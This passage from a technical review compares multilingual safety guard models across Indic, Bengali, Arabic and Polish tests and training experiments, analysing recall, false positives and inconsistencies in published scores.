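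The guard models' errors in Ewe are hard to explain, because the translated Ewe policies have the highest average score of the ten languages. The guard models may be weak in Ewe, as the researchers believe. But the language model that scored the translations may also be weak in Ewe, and no Ewe speaker checked them. Some of the errors may therefore come from the test's translations.

### Ten South Asian languages

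The IndicGuard test set is a machine translation of English and Hindi text from NVIDIA's Nemotron safety dataset. The paper compares the 4-billion-parameter IndicGuard model with CultureGuard, whose creators published that dataset. The table gives F1 for prompts, covering both the safe and harmful classes.

| Language | IndicGuard | Fall from English | CultureGuard | Fall from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
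| English | 89.1 | – | 86.0 | – |
| Hindi | 88.7 | 0.4 | 83.1 | 2.9 |
| Gujarati | 88.6 | 0.5 | 81.8 | 4.1 |
| Marathi | 88.6 | 0.5 | 82.8 | 3.2 |
| Telugu | 88.1 | 1.0 | 81.3 | 4.6 |
| Punjabi | 88.0 | 1.1 | 80.5 | 5.5 |
| Kannada | 88.0 | 1.1 | 81.6 | 4.4 |
| Bengali | 87.8 | 1.3 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
| Urdu | 87.4 | 1.7 | 80.2 | 5.8 |
| Malayalam | 87.4 | 1.7 | 78.9 | 7.1 |
| Tamil | 87.2 | 1.9 | 81.8 | 4.1 |

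IndicGuard has a gap of less than 2 points in every language. Its training and test data come from the same dataset and translation service, so the gap would probably be larger on unfamiliar text.

The two models differ most clearly on jailbreak prompts. Their scores are almost equal in English (95.1 for IndicGuard and 95.3 for CultureGuard), but CultureGuard falls to 91.8 in Hindi, the one South Asian language in the original dataset, and to 86.3 in Tamil, 86.0 in Telugu, 85.5 in Urdu and 82.4 in Malayalam. IndicGuard stays above 90 in all five languages.

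The comparison on replies is less reliable. In every language, CultureGuard's overall score for replies matches, to four decimal places, its score without the jailbreaks, which is probably a copying error.

#### Does IndicGuard over-block?

*IndicGuard* reports that the model wrongly flags none of the safe prompts in XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with safe ones that merely sound dangerous. But other figures in the same table suggest that the developers counted only one prompt as safe. Accuracy is 58.67% overall and 58.57% on the unsafe prompts, which matches 264 correct answers out of 450 and 263 out of 449.

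XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. If IndicGuard flagged 263 of the 450, at least 63 of the flagged prompts must have been safe, which would make its false positive rate at least 25%.

### Bengali in three written forms

Bengali speakers often write online in Latin letters or mix Bengali with other languages. *BanglaShield* tests guard models on 2,049 prompts (1,351 unsafe and 698 safe), each in three forms: Bengali script, Latin letters, and a mixed form with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. Software produced the Latin and mixed versions, and nobody checked them by hand, so they may differ from what people actually type.

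Each cell gives recall first and then the false positive rate, both in percent.

| Model | Bengali script | Mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43 / 1 | 40 / 1 | 48 / 20 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 67 / 2 | 65 / 2 | 40 / 6 |
| IndicGuard 4B | 70 / 11 | 68 / 10 | 37 / 5 |

In Bengali script, Llama Guard 3 misses more than half of the unsafe prompts but almost never flags a safe one. Bengali is not on PolyGuard's list of supported languages, but PolyGuard's recall is nearly as high as IndicGuard's, and it produces far fewer false positives.

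When Bengali is written in Latin letters, PolyGuard and IndicGuard miss about 60% of the unsafe prompts, far more than in Bengali script. Llama Guard 3 flags slightly more unsafe prompts in Latin letters, but it also flags a fifth of the safe ones, twenty times as many as in Bengali script. Its F1 score doesn't reflect these extra false positives. Calculated from these rates, F1 for the unsafe class is 0.60 in Bengali script and 0.61 in Latin letters.

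The false positive rates would probably be higher on more varied text. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 are product complaints that the researchers made by putting customer reviews into templates. A guard model that flags 11% of this set may well flag a larger share of harmless questions that mention drugs or weapons.

#### How serious the missed prompts are

The "unsafe" prompts include insults and prejudiced remarks that don't ask for harmful help. The researchers think a chatbot should normally answer these, so a guard model could reasonably let them through. They sort unsafe prompts into three levels. The most serious, "severe", covers requests about subjects such as violent crime, weapons and suicide.

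| Recall on severe prompts | Bengali script | Mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 63.5% | 59.3% | 63.1% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 83.8% | 81.4% | 55.5% |
| IndicGuard 4B | 83.6% | 81.6% | 48.5% |

All three models do better on these prompts in Bengali script, but PolyGuard still misses one in six and Llama Guard 3 misses more than a third. Llama Guard 3 caught 91% of the plain Bengali requests in SimpleSafetyTests, so recall clearly depends on the kind of request as well as the language. *BanglaShield* has no English version of its prompts, so it can't measure how much recall each model loses between English and Bengali.

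The researchers also estimated what would happen if each guard model filtered prompts for six chatbots. Without a filter, the chatbots complied with 35.8% of Bengali-script requests in the two more serious levels. Llama Guard 3 would reduce this to 27.5%, PolyGuard to 19.6% and IndicGuard to 16.5%. For requests in Latin letters, the rate without a filter was 34.0%, and Llama Guard 3 would reduce it the most, to 19.3%. An operator who looked only at harmful replies would choose Llama Guard 3 for that text and might not notice the false positives.

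BanglaShield's own small classifier misses at most 1% of the unsafe prompts in any form. However, it was trained on the same six datasets and review templates used to build the test, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle new text.

### Arabic replies

FanarGuard, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, judges replies in English and Arabic. The table compares it with other guard models on five datasets of prompts and replies. Each cell gives the F1 score on the English text, then on the Arabic translation.

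| Test set | Items | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 2B | WildGuard 7B | PolyGuard 7B | FanarGuard 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | about 33,400 | 70 / 66 | 76 / 71 | 83 / 48 | 78 / 80 | 83 / 81 |
| SafeRLHF | 16,422 | 89 / 84 | 79 / 75 | 93 / 65 | 90 / 90 | 93 / 92 |
| WildGuardMix | 1,725 | 70 / 64 | 56 / 50 | 75 / 49 | 78 / 77 | 74 / 73 |
| HarmBench | 602 | 85 / 81 | 69 / 66 | 86 / 64 | 75 / 80 | 83 / 77 |
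| XSTest, with replies | 446 | 90 / 86 | 61 / 55 | 95 / 58 | 71 / 78 | 89 / 88 |
| Average | – | 81 / 76 | 68 / 63 | 86 / 57 | 78 / 81 | 84 / 82 |

WildGuard has the highest average in English and the lowest of these five models in Arabic. Its F1 falls by 22 to 37 points on every set, so the drop isn't due to one unusual set. MD-Judge, another guard model trained mainly on English, falls further, from an average of 85 to 29. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma each lose about 5 points, although neither officially supports Arabic.

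The WildGuardMix row can be compared with earlier results because PolyGuardPrompts comes from the same English conversations. Fatehkia and colleagues used a separate Arabic translation, but their F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are within 2 points of those from Alibaba's AAIG team in both languages. WildGuard's steep fall is therefore unlikely to come from errors in one translation.

ShieldGemma's scores differ more between the two tests. On the same set, Fatehkia and colleagues report scores of 60 in English and 57 in Arabic for the 9-billion-parameter version, about 17 and 21 points more than the AAIG team found. The gap between the languages is also smaller. Fatehkia and colleagues chose a low threshold of 0.17 for this version because it gave the best F1 on training data. ShieldGemma's poor Arabic results in other tests may therefore be partly due to a badly chosen threshold.

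#### PolyGuard's higher scores in Arabic

PolyGuard scores higher in Arabic than in English on three of the five sets. False positives may be the reason, since PolyGuard is unlikely to interpret a translation better than the original. Its English score is much lower than Llama Guard 3's on XSTest, whose prompts are meant to provoke false positives. If PolyGuard flags many safe replies in English and fewer in Arabic, its F1 can rise even if it also catches fewer harmful replies. The paper doesn't report false positive rates, so its results can't confirm this explanation. PolyGuard's F1 is similar in the two languages, but its errors may differ.

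#### Arab cultural norms

Fatehkia and colleagues wanted to measure whether a guard model recognises replies that offend Arab readers, which a translated test set doesn't do. They collected 1,008 questions, most of them from users who had reported a chatbot's reply as culturally inappropriate. Three bilingual annotators scored 1,448 replies from 1 to 5 for respect towards Arab and Islamic values.

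FanarGuard's 4-billion-parameter version was off by 0.79 points on average, compared with 0.80 for a human annotator. The comparison slightly favours the model, because its scores are compared with the average of three annotators, while each annotator is compared with only the other two. The test doesn't include Llama Guard, WildGuard or PolyGuard. Many operators wouldn't want to block a reply, such as one that describes frog meat as safe to eat, just because it conflicts with a local norm.

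### Polish text with spelling errors

Krasnodębska and colleagues avoided translation by having language models write the questions and replies in Polish. Llama Guard labelled more than 7,000 of these texts, mostly replies, and three annotators corrected the labels. All three reviewed the first 100 texts and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92), and a single annotator reviewed each remaining text. This method may favour Llama Guard, because annotators can be inclined to accept an existing label.

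The researchers then made a copy of the 900 test texts with 1 to 20 randomly chosen changes in each. The changes include typing errors, missing Polish accents, swapped letters and scanning software errors. An English equivalent would be changing "bomb" to "bom6". The meaning stays largely the same, so a good guard model should classify both versions the same way.

The table compares the macro F1 scores of released guard models with those of two versions of HerBERT, a small Polish language model that the researchers trained as a classifier. They trained one version only on their own 6,487 Polish training texts, and the other on those texts plus more than 140,000 translated examples.

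| Model | Original text | Altered text | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 74.5 | 66.5 | 8.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 76.6 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.0 | 75.3 | 8.7 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 87.1 | 81.4 | 5.7 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92.4 | 88.2 | 4.2 |
| HerBERT, Polish texts only | 92.7 | 91.3 | 1.4 |
| HerBERT, with translations | 93.5 | 87.9 | 5.6 |

On the original text, PolyGuard 7B and the Polish-only HerBERT are practically tied, since the 0.3-point gap amounts to only a few of the 900 texts. On the altered text, HerBERT leads by 3 points, and its score drops much less than those of the general guard models. For an operator who needs only Polish, a small specialised classifier can therefore do as well as a much larger multilingual one.

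This advantage may not extend to other Polish text, because HerBERT's training and test texts come from the same collection and the same annotators labelled both. On replies from WildGuardMix translated into Polish, the Polish-only version has a macro F1 of 67.8, below Llama Guard 3's 78.4. The version also trained on translations scores 82.8, but some of those translations come from WildGuardMix's training data.

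Llama Guard 3 scores 78.9 on the English WildGuardMix replies and only half a point less in Polish, although Meta doesn't list Polish as a supported language. On the researchers' own test, it does better on the Polish originals (84.0) than on a machine translation into English (78.6). The unchecked translation and the use of Llama Guard's labels as a starting point could both contribute to that difference.

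Krasnodębska and colleagues report macro F1 but don't report recall or false positives separately, so their scores don't show how often a model makes each kind of error. With 700 harmful texts and 200 safe ones, Llama Guard 3's score of 84.0 could mean that it misses 17% of the harmful texts and flags no safe ones, or that it catches every harmful text and wrongly flags about 42% of the safe ones. The lower scores on altered text are equally ambiguous. The guard models may miss misspelt threats, as PolyGuard and IndicGuard miss harmful Bengali in Latin letters, or they may flag text because its spelling is unfamiliar, as Llama Guard 3 seems to do with the same Bengali text.

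## Training experiments that change the gap

Comparing released guard models cannot explain the language gap, because the models differ in too many ways. Several teams have instead trained multiple versions of a guard model, changing one thing at a time. Some changed the base model, the general language model that developers fine-tune into a guard model. Others changed the training languages, the training method or the data source.

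### The same data on three base models

Kumar and colleagues trained all three PolyGuard models on the same 1.91 million examples. They built two of them on different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and the third on Mistral AI's Ministral. The table shows how many points each model's F1 score drops from English to the average of the other languages.

| Test set | Qwen2.5, 7B | Ministral, 8B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B |
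|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 8.1 | 7.7 | 20.7 |
| MultiJail, Llama Guard labels | 7.5 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Aegis, translated | 4.9 | 5.8 | 11.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation, translated | 4.9 | 4.4 | 6.3 |

On RTP-LX and MultiJail, the smallest model scores slightly higher in English than the 7-billion-parameter one, so it has learned the task. Its score drops far more outside English, although both models were trained on the same data. The gap therefore depends heavily on how well the base model handles other languages. Some of the test languages are not among PolyGuard's 17, and the smallest model may be especially weak in those.

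### CREST: 13 training languages for 100

Bansal and Mishra built CREST on XLM-R, a small language model pretrained on text in 100 languages. They wanted to find out whether a guard model can work in all 100 with safety data in only a few. They chose the training languages as follows:

1. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages, using several translation systems.
2. XLM-R represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, a long list of numbers. They averaged the token vectors in each prompt, and then averaged the prompts to get one vector per language.
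3. They used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to sort the languages into eight clusters.
4. They picked well-resourced languages from each cluster, translated about 30,000 English training examples into them, and fine-tuned XLM-R to label text as safe or unsafe.

For a language $l$ with $N_l$ prompts, where prompt $i$ has $T_i$ tokens with vectors $h_{i,t}$, the second step is

$$\mu_l = \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} h_{i,t}$$

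The clusters mostly follow language families and regions, with some exceptions. Indonesian is in a cluster with Filipino, but its close relative Malay is in one with Chinese and Japanese. It isn't clear why there are eight clusters. The paper says that eight gives the highest inertia, but inertia measures how far points lie from the centre of their cluster, so it is highest with only one cluster.

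#### Scores in untrained languages

The paper gives separate scores for only 17 of the 100 languages. The table covers English and the 11 low-resource languages that Bansal and Mishra used for testing but not for training. Each score is the average F1 on six safety test sets, machine-translated for every language except English. Only CREST-Base, the smaller version, is available to download.

| Language | Training languages in its cluster | CREST-Base | CREST-Large |
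|---|---|---|---|
| English (trained) | English, German | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| Javanese | Filipino | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Slovenian | Czech, Finnish, Russian | 82.2 | 86.3 |
| Galician | Spanish | 82.9 | 86.1 |
| Marathi | Hindi, Tamil | 83.4 | 85.6 |
| Georgian | Arabic | 80.8 | 85.0 |
| Thai | Chinese, Vietnamese | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| Sinhala | Hindi, Tamil | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| Afrikaans | English, German | 82.7 | 84.0 |
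| Hausa | Swahili | 79.1 | 83.9 |
| Pashto | Arabic | 81.0 | 83.6 |
| Icelandic | English, German | 78.5 | 82.6 |

CREST-Large loses less than 4 points in its worst language, Icelandic, and CREST-Base loses 6 in Thai. Bansal and Mishra suggest that XLM-R handles Icelandic poorly because it splits the language's long, inflected words into many pieces. In the larger European languages, training on the language itself makes no visible difference. CREST-Large averages 85.6 in German and Spanish, which were in the training data, and 85.8 in French, Italian and Portuguese, which were not.

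These averages understate the gap because four of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts. On those four, CREST-Large averages 88.7 in English and 88.4 in the 11 untrained languages. On the two sets that include safe prompts, it averages 81.7 and 77.5, a gap of about 4 points. The model probably flags more safe prompts in the untrained languages than in English.

The problem is clearest in Thai. On RedTeam2k, one of the harmful-only sets, CREST-Large's recall is 79% in Thai and 71% in English. On JBB-Behaviors, where half the prompts are safe, its F1 is 68.6 in Thai and 78.1 in English. A model that flagged every prompt would score 66.7 on JBB-Behaviors. If about half the prompts in the other mixed set are harmful, that model would average about 89 over all six sets, more than CREST-Large does in any language in the table.

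#### Transfer within and between clusters

Bansal and Mishra tested the clusters by training separate models on Hindi, on Chinese and on both. They evaluated each model in six languages from the South Asian cluster and six from the East and Southeast Asian cluster. The table separates the harmful-only sets from the mixed ones.

| Tested in | Trained on | F1, four harmful-only sets | F1, two mixed sets |
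|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian cluster | Chinese | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| South Asian cluster | Hindi | 91.0 | 76.8 |
| South Asian cluster | Both | 93.8 | 75.3 |
| East and Southeast Asian cluster | Hindi | 88.4 | 78.3 |
| East and Southeast Asian cluster | Chinese | 89.2 | 79.2 |
| East and Southeast Asian cluster | Both | 92.5 | 77.0 |

Training on a language from the same cluster helps in all four comparisons, but the advantage is only about 1 point on the mixed sets. Bansal and Mishra conclude that Hindi and Chinese complement each other, because the model trained on both has the highest overall average. Its lead comes entirely from the harmful-only sets. On the mixed sets, it does worst in both clusters, so it has probably just learned to flag more text.

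The choice of language within a cluster can matter more. Across 15 South Asian languages, a model trained on Hindi averages 85.6, one trained on Kannada 84.8, and one trained on Sindhi, which has much less text available, only 78.0. The Sindhi model scores 85.6 in Sindhi, so its training data was usable, but what it learned doesn't carry over well to the other languages. The Hindi model scores 86.1 in Sindhi without training on Sindhi, and 83.9 in Assamese, where a model trained on Assamese scores 84.7. For these two languages, training on Hindi, a better-resourced relative, worked about as well as training on translated data in the language itself.

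The experiments don't show that clustering is a good way to choose the 13 languages, because they don't compare that set with another 13, such as the most widely spoken or a random selection.

### Reasoning before the label

Chen and colleagues improved recall in Bengali without adding any Bengali safety data at first. They started with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 1,000 English examples, and trained several versions of a guard model called ConsistentGuard:

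- **Plain fine-tuning** teaches the model to give a label without reasoning.
- **Reinforcement learning** follows the recipe of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The guard model writes out its reasoning before the label, and training rewards correct labels in the right format.
- **Extra rewards** favour reasoning of about 512 tokens that doesn't repeat the same three-word phrases.
- **Alignment** uses translations of the examples into the five other languages. It pairs a failed answer in one language with a successful answer to the same request in another, and trains the model to prefer the successful one.

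The table gives recall on the 100 harmful requests in SimpleSafetyTests, converted from F1. Each of the last two rows adds a different alignment method to the version with extra rewards.

| Version | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 94% | 95% | 92% | 87% | 67% | 53% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 93% | 90% | 91% | 77% | 76% |
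| With extra rewards | 94% | 92% | 86% | 86% | 81% | 81% |
| With standard alignment | 93% | 92% | 81% | 84% | 82% | 81% |
| With constrained alignment | 96% | 94% | 84% | 86% | 81% | 82% |

The Bengali F1 score rises from 69.3 with plain fine-tuning to 86.4 with reinforcement learning and 89.5 with the extra rewards. All three versions learned the task from English examples. Qwen2.5 must therefore already have understood many of the Bengali requests, but plain fine-tuning in English didn't teach it to apply its safety training to them.

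One possible reason is that the reasoning works as translation. The examples that taught the model to reason begin with an instruction to understand the conversation in English, so the model may restate a Bengali request in English and then judge the English version. The reasoning isn't always accurate. In the paper's example, a user asks how to set up a camping tent, and the model describes this as asking for a workout routine before correctly labelling it safe.

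The step from plain fine-tuning to reinforcement learning changes both the training method and the form of the answer, so either could explain the gain. The extra rewards raise recall by 5 points in Bengali and 4 in Hindi but lower it by 4 or 5 in English, Chinese and Japanese, so part of the narrowing comes from worse results in those three languages. With 100 requests, differences this small may be noise, but the 23-point gain in Bengali from reinforcement learning is too large to be noise.

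Standard alignment does not improve the Bengali score and lowers the Chinese one. On ToxicChat, which includes safe prompts, the Chinese macro F1 falls from 81.4 to 73.6. The constrained version, which penalises changes to the model's behaviour on the successful answers, avoids this loss but raises the Bengali score by less than 1 point.

SimpleSafetyTests has no safe prompts, so it cannot show whether the model gained recall in Bengali by flagging more text of every kind. On the sets with safe prompts, the final model's macro F1 is still lower in Bengali than in English, by 7 points on OpenAI Moderation and 11 on ToxicChat. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning can widen the gap. On ToxicChat, GuardReasoner loses 10 points from English to Bengali, about twice as many as Llama Guard 3-8B, which doesn't reason.

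### Translated examples and real conversations

Kumar and colleagues also trained versions of each PolyGuard model on only part of its data. One used only the translated examples, and another used only the 430,000 real conversations, taken from two public collections of chatbot logs. The table compares them with the full version on three groups of tests. The PolyGuardPrompts column averages seven measures, including F1 for prompts, replies and refusals. The multilingual column shows average F1, and the Patronus AI column shows average recall on harmful text.

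| Base model | Training data | PolyGuardPrompts | Four multilingual collections | Patronus AI collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Translated | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Real | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |
| Ministral, 8B | Translated | 84.3 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| Ministral, 8B | Real | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.8 |
| Ministral, 8B | Both | 83.4 | 73.9 | 77.3 |
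| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Translated | 82.2 | 70.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Real | 59.4 | 65.1 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Both | 80.1 | 70.4 | 78.8 |

Which training data works best depends on the test. Translated data alone is best on PolyGuardPrompts, which comes from the same source. When trained on real conversations alone, the two larger models do at least as well on the multilingual collections as they do with translated data, and better on the Patronus AI collections. They do this with less than a third as many examples. The smallest model does worse with real conversations alone on every test. It may need more data, or it may gain more from seeing the same content in many languages.

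This experiment gives little evidence about the language gap, because each column averages over languages and the last two also include English. The two kinds of data also differ in topic and labelling. Sexual content is much more common in the real conversations, and GPT-4o alone labelled them. Real conversations may help because they resemble the test texts, rather than because people wrote them in their own languages.

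#### Removing poor translations

Removing poor translations from the training data, which seem an obvious cause of the gap, gave mixed results. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to imitate GPT-4o's judgements of translation quality and used it to filter the data. The Ministral version of PolyGuard then improved on most test sets, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version got worse on most. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the poor translations resemble the messy text in some of the tests, so training on them may have helped the Qwen version.

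The filter recognised only 73% of bad translations, and removing examples left less data to train on. Still, PolyGuard seems to tolerate many translation errors. GPT-4o checked the French translator's work on test conversations and rated only 28% of the translated replies entirely correct, but PolyGuard 7B's F1 is within 4 points of its English score on French prompts and within 6 on French replies.

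Joshi and colleagues instead filter translations by safety label. They translate each text back into English, run an English guard model on the result and check whether the label has changed. This catches translations that lose the harmful meaning, which matters more for a guard model than awkward grammar. It misses errors that the translation back into English undoes.

### Balancing safe and harmful translations

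*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that translating only harmful examples taught its classifier to treat non-Latin script as dangerous. Its developers then translated matching safe and harmful examples into every language, but they report that this only partly solved the problem.

| Language group | 0.8B: harmful prompts missed | 0.8B: safe prompts flagged | 4B: harmful prompts missed | 4B: safe prompts flagged |
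|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| European and Hebrew | 1.0% | 16.2% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 2.0% | 22.9% | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| Indic | 5.8% | 68.5% | 9.3% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 8.7% | 62.7% | 12.0% | 52.6% |

The reported overall averages match these rows if each row is weighted by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts. That set has only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai, so the last two rows probably describe just those languages. In both rows, the smaller model flags about two thirds of the safe prompts.

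Script alone can't be the cause, because the model does about as well in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic as in English. The developers blame a shortage of harmful examples in the two weak groups, Indic and Southeast Asian, but their own figures contradict this. Harmful examples make up 29% of the Indic data and 30% of the Southeast Asian data, more than in any other non-English group except the African languages. Both groups also have about as much data per language, on average, as the European group. A shortage of harmful examples would more likely make a model miss harmful text than flag safe text. The cause could be the base model or the translations, but no experiment has separated their effects.

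### Translating the input into English

Another way to close the gap is to translate every message into English before checking it for harm. X-Guard, which Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built for 132 languages, does this with a fine-tuned mBART-50 translation model. A 3-billion-parameter guard model then classifies the English text. In the developers' tests, recall on harmful text is 96% in English and 65% in the other languages.

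The classifier always receives English, so its weakness in other languages can't directly explain the 31-point drop. Unless the non-English test texts were harder, most of the loss must come from translation. The original mBART-50 covers 50 languages, so the translator had to learn at least 82 of the 132 during fine-tuning.

Other developers have documented translation errors, though when translating out of English. TowerInstruct, one of the two systems that Kumar and colleagues used, doesn't support Hindi, and GPT-4o rated 98% of its Hindi translations of prompts as bad. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports repeated words in more than 27% of one system's Yoruba output. Another system responded to a harmful prompt with a refusal in Swahili instead of translating it. Translators can also soften a request, and if this happens before the text reaches a guard model, the model has no harmful content left to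 detect.

Translating text into English therefore helps only if the translation reduces the guard model's accuracy less than working in the original language does. In the Polish study, Llama Guard 3 did worse on the English translation than on the original. Translation is more promising for a model such as WildGuard, which does well in English but misses most toxic prompts in Arabic. Testing whether it helps requires running the same classifier on the original and translated text and measuring both false positives and recall.

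### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these experiments compares English-only training with multilingual training on the same base model and the same examples. The closest comparison is between WildGuard, trained on English conversations, and PolyGuard, trained largely on translations of those conversations. PolyGuard does much better on Arabic prompts but no better on English ones, which strongly suggests that multilingual data helps. However, the two were built on different base models, and PolyGuard was also trained on real conversations.

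There is also no comparison of translated training data with an equal amount written by native speakers, although multilingual guard models rely heavily on translations, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes. The tests for CREST are mostly machine translations too, so they can't show what training on translations leaves out. On a set of questions about local cultural harms, CREST-Large's F1 is 56.8, which means it catches only about 40% of them. Bansal and Mishra see this as a sign of the limits of translated data. The questions could also be hard for other reasons, and measuring the effect of translation would require a version of CREST trained on native text.

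## Whether the gap narrows from one generation to the next

Training on more languages narrows the language gap, but releasing a newer model does not by itself. When NVIDIA made its English guard model, Nemotron Safety Guard, multilingual, the gap on NVIDIA's own prompts fell from 25 F1 points to 1.5. However, Llama Guard 4 scores lower than Llama Guard 3 in most languages, and IBM's Granite Guardian improved slightly in English from one version to the next but got worse in other languages.

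These comparisons are valid only when one team tested both generations in the same way. Published scores for the same model on the same test set can differ by almost 40 points, which is more than most changes between generations.

### Why one model gets several scores on the same test

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 guard models on six older test sets and a new one of their own. The table compares the average scores they reported on RTP-LX prompts with those from three other teams. NVIDIA's scores come from Joshi and colleagues.

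| Model | Qwen team, 40 languages | AAIG team | NVIDIA, 9 languages | BabelSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 47.0 | 64 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 41.7 | 44.3 | 39.1 | 57 |
| Nemotron V2 | 42.7 | 48.0 | 66.5 | – |
| PolyGuard 7B | 80.9 | 79.5 | 87.0 | 96 |

The choice of languages explains most of the difference for Nemotron V2, which averages 42.7 in the Qwen team's test and 66.5 in NVIDIA's. Both teams report separate scores for English, Chinese, Arabic, Spanish, French and Japanese, and over those six languages its averages are 66 and 70. PolyGuard's overall averages differ by 6 points, but its averages over the same six languages are 89.0 and 89.2, so the difference comes from the other languages in each test.

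#### A copying error

Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter model averages about 46 on RTP-LX in loose mode in both Alibaba teams' tests, but *OpenGuardrails* reports 84.9. The higher figure is almost certainly a copying error. The strict-mode row for this model in *OpenGuardrails* matches the row for the 8-billion-parameter model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, except for a difference of 0.1 in Korean, and the loose-mode row in *OpenGuardrails* is within 0.3 of its strict-mode row in every language.

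The Qwen team's scores by language give the 4-billion-parameter model an average of 81.6 in strict mode and 45.8 in loose mode. The two modes therefore can't really be as close on this test as *OpenGuardrails* implies.

#### A model that ignores its input

The BabelSafe results for Llama Guard 3-1B are probably also wrong. The model flags 46% of the harmful prompts and 46% of the safe ones in the simplest part of the new benchmark, and 45% to 47% of both kinds in the harder parts. Shan and colleagues also found that the model performed at chance level, although it did well on SimpleSafetyTests.

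A weak model would still flag more of the obvious prompts than the subtle ones, so a constant share suggests that the text had no effect on the answer. This could happen if a formatting fault left the message out of the input and the software sampled the answer from the model's output probabilities. Zhao and colleagues call the model's behaviour unstable but give no cause. Their results for this model shouldn't count as evidence about languages or generations.

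The faulty row helps explain other figures in the same table, because F1 is easy to predict for a model that flags 45% of everything. On the replies in PolyGuardPrompts, about 17% of which are harmful, its F1 should be 25, which matches the table. On MultiJail, where every prompt is harmful, its F1 should be 62, but the table has 45. The scores on XSafety (44) and the code-switched set CSRT (42) are also too low for F1. These three columns are labelled F1 but appear to contain recall. Llama Guard 3-8B's score of 63 on MultiJail supports this, since a recall of 63% there gives an F1 of 77, close to the 78 that other teams report.

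The RTP-LX column probably contains recall too, which makes the disagreement there larger. An F1 of 47 on this mostly harmful set implies that Llama Guard 3 catches about 31% of the toxic prompts, not 64%. The choice of languages probably doesn't explain the difference, because the model's F1 is between 44 and 55 in all ten languages the AAIG team reports separately. A different cut-off for "harmful" is more plausible. If Zhao and colleagues counted only the more toxic prompts as harmful, unlike Kumar and colleagues, every model would catch a larger share. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues don't state their cut-off.

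#### Modes and instructions

Zhao and colleagues also don't say which mode of Qwen3Guard they used, but their scores on PolyGuardPrompts suggest loose mode. They report scores 3 to 5 points higher than the AAIG team's for the two Llama Guard models, PolyGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Their scores for the three sizes of Qwen3Guard are 2 to 3 points above the AAIG team's loose-mode scores, but slightly below its strict-mode scores.

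PolyGuard's scores for replies are harder to reconcile, at 57 in the BabelSafe results and 74 to 76 in the other teams' tests. Version 3 of Nemotron Safety Guard also scores lower in the BabelSafe results, at 60 compared with 73 in NVIDIA's test, while Llama Guard 3 is within about 3 points of its usual score. The instructions given to the models may explain the differences. A tester who reads the wrong PolyGuard label or leaves out the user's prompt could get a much lower score.

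### Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4

From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 3, scores rose both in English and in other languages. On MultiJail, Kumar and colleagues found that F1 rose from 77.5 to 79.9 in English and from 62.4 to 78.1 in nine other languages, so the gap fell from 15 points to 2. On Meta's test of replies, the English score rose from 87.7 to 93.9 and the average of seven other languages rose from 82.3 to 87.6, so the gap grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.3. MultiJail includes Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, where Llama Guard 2 may have had more room to improve.

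Llama Guard 4 reversed much of this progress. Joshi and colleagues tested it and Llama Guard 3 in English and eight other languages: Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese. The table gives F1 and the language gap, with averages calculated from the paper's scores for each language.

| Test set | Llama Guard 3: English | Eight others | Gap | Llama Guard 4: English | Eight others | Gap |
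|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's prompts | 77.4 | 71.1 | 6.3 | 71.6 | 66.9 | 4.7 |
| NVIDIA's replies | 64.3 | 60.1 | 4.3 | 64.2 | 57.0 | 7.2 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, prompts | 76.2 | 66.2 | 9.9 | 73.8 | 60.5 | 13.3 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, replies | 69.6 | 64.1 | 5.6 | 66.1 | 51.4 | 14.7 |
| RTP-LX, prompts | 49.5 | 46.7 | 2.7 | 38.8 | 39.2 | −0.4 |

The gap widens on three of the five tests and narrows on the other two only because the English score fell further than the rest. Japanese is a partial exception to the decline, as its scores rose slightly on NVIDIA's prompts and by 5 points on RTP-LX.

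Meta's own comparison also shows a decline on non-English replies, but a small improvement in English that doesn't appear in NVIDIA's results. The two tests use different data and metrics, so both could be correct.

#### Recall on MultiJail

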